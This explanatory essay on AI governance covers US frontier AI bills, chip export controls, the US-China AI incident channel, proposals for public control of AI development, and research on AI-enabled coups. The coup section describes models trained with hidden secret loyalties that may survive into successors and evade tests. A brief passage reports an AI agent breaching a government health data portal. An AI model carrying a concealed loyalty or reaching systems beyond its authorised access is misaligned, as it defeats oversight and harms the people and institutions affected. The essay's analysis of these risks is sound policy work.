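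The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its most important provision would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or even use inside the company after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

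In November Trahan was reworking the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under the new version, the commerce secretary would still be the one to issue an emergency order. The president can fire the secretary at will, so the order would probably never come under a president who opposed slowing AI down. Congress could reduce this dependence on the president by also letting another body issue the order.

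Other bills go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured computer systems. If meeting one criterion were enough, some current models might qualify. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Both bills would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

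The federal government already has one strong power over AI: it decides who may buy the best American chips. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. On 16 November it moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. One department can therefore both expand and restrict Chinese access to chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit that discretion by permanently banning sales of the most advanced chips to China.

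### The American and Chinese presidents

In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

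Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares his account with that of China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers much more, but it is hard to rely on when only one side describes it that way.

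A warning channel could still do some good, because an accident can look like an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* mentions that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia. If a similar agent got into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might suspect the American government. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports, so Chinese officials might have to depend on an American company volunteering the information to Washington.

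The dialogue requires much less than the Baruch Plan did, which is why both countries could accept it. Neither has to give up models, chips or data centres, or admit inspectors. In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump opposed what he called globalist regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The agreement also exists in large part because of Trump and Xi themselves. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported.

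### Proposals for public control of development

Some people want governments to build advanced AI themselves, or at least to control whoever does. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people in most intellectual work. A single national project would end the race between American companies, and the government could guard it better against theft. But China might respond by speeding up its own work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival might also sabotage such a project.

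A joint international laboratory is meant to avoid that contest. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that one international body should develop the most advanced AI while its members banned the work everywhere else. The reasoning resembles that of the 1946 plan for atomic energy, because any large training run outside the laboratory would be a violation. Someone would still have to detect such runs, and the members would have to agree on who controls the laboratory's models. The leading country would also give up the most by joining.

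Amodei's suggestion of joint oversight by elected governments is less definite. In his CBS interview he said he wanted several governments involved because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. When asked whether he would hand over Anthropic, he did not commit. Obsolete compared this to an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The comparison is partly unfair, because Amodei also wants binding national law much sooner. But the United States did not let the people who had built the bomb set the terms of public control over atomic energy.

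### Seizing power without other people's help

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that putting one government in charge of advanced AI could be dangerous even if the AI worked exactly as intended. Like Alexander, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse to help someone seize power. In August 1991, for example, hardliners' attempt to take over the Soviet government collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

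A simple calculation illustrates how much this check could weaken if AI replaced people who might refuse. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 people, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 would cooperate is about 12 per cent. If AI did the work of 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three would all cooperate is about 73 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence each other.

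Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make such a coup more likely:

- Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, for instance in the military, instead of to the law.
- Someone with enough access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which might survive as the model helped to train its successors.
- A few people could have exclusive access to models that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

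A head of government, a general or an executive at an AI company could use AI to seize power. An elected leader might do this without a conventional coup, by using AI to remove the checks on their power one by one.

Their safeguards are meant to keep powerful AI under the control of several people. Developers would write rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, train their models to follow those rules, and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. They would also give several groups access to the strongest capabilities and keep records of how people inside the company use them. Governments would make such rules binding, buy AI from more than one supplier, and avoid military systems that obey a single person.

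Of these safeguards, keeping records of staff use is fairly straightforward, but nobody yet has a reliable test for a loyalty that a capable model is hiding. A military system that refuses unlawful orders needs a way to tell which orders are lawful, and people often disagree about that in a constitutional crisis. Its designers would have to choose which court or legislature it defers to before the crisis began.

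The White House accord addresses little of this. Its wording on monitoring a model's alignment could cover secret loyalties, but none of its four layers limits what a president or an executive may do with a model that works as intended. The Super Intelligence Force reports only to the president and his chief of staff. A national project with that reporting line would, under any president, create the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about.

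### Few projects or many

The main argument against dispersed control is that it leads to races and misuse. When five developers can each act alone, the least cautious of them determines the risk, and each has a reason to hurry. Spreading the strongest capabilities more widely also gives terrorists and criminals a better chance of getting them. Someone who thinks the next models could help start a pandemic may reasonably fear misuse more than a coup.

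Hadshar and Davidson considered this trade-off in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively concluded that merging the Western developers would be a mistake. They thought a single project would concentrate far more power than several would, and that it was unclear whether a merger would reduce racing overall, since China might speed up in response.

The number of AI projects matters less if several independent bodies control each one. A single laboratory that needs consent from a legislative committee, a court and an outside evaluator for its riskiest steps spreads power more widely than five companies that each obey one founder. But if a president or party captured all those bodies, there would be no rival project to resist. Having several projects, each under binding public rules, offers some protection against both political capture and control by a single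 founder, although the projects would keep competing unless the rules also limited the pace of development.

In a podcast interview in August, Altman said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He thought fear of losing control of AI could bring this about, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley inferred that this was a veiled reference to Amodei. Altman himself runs one of the handful of leading AI companies, OpenAI, which keeps its most powerful models closed.

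His worry is a good argument against letting a government or a single company hold the only advanced AI. It is a weaker argument against a regulator that can block a dangerous model, because that power doesn't give the regulator an AI of its own to use against anyone. Such a regulator can still do harm, for example by blocking one company and sparing companies it favors, so courts need to be able to review its decisions.
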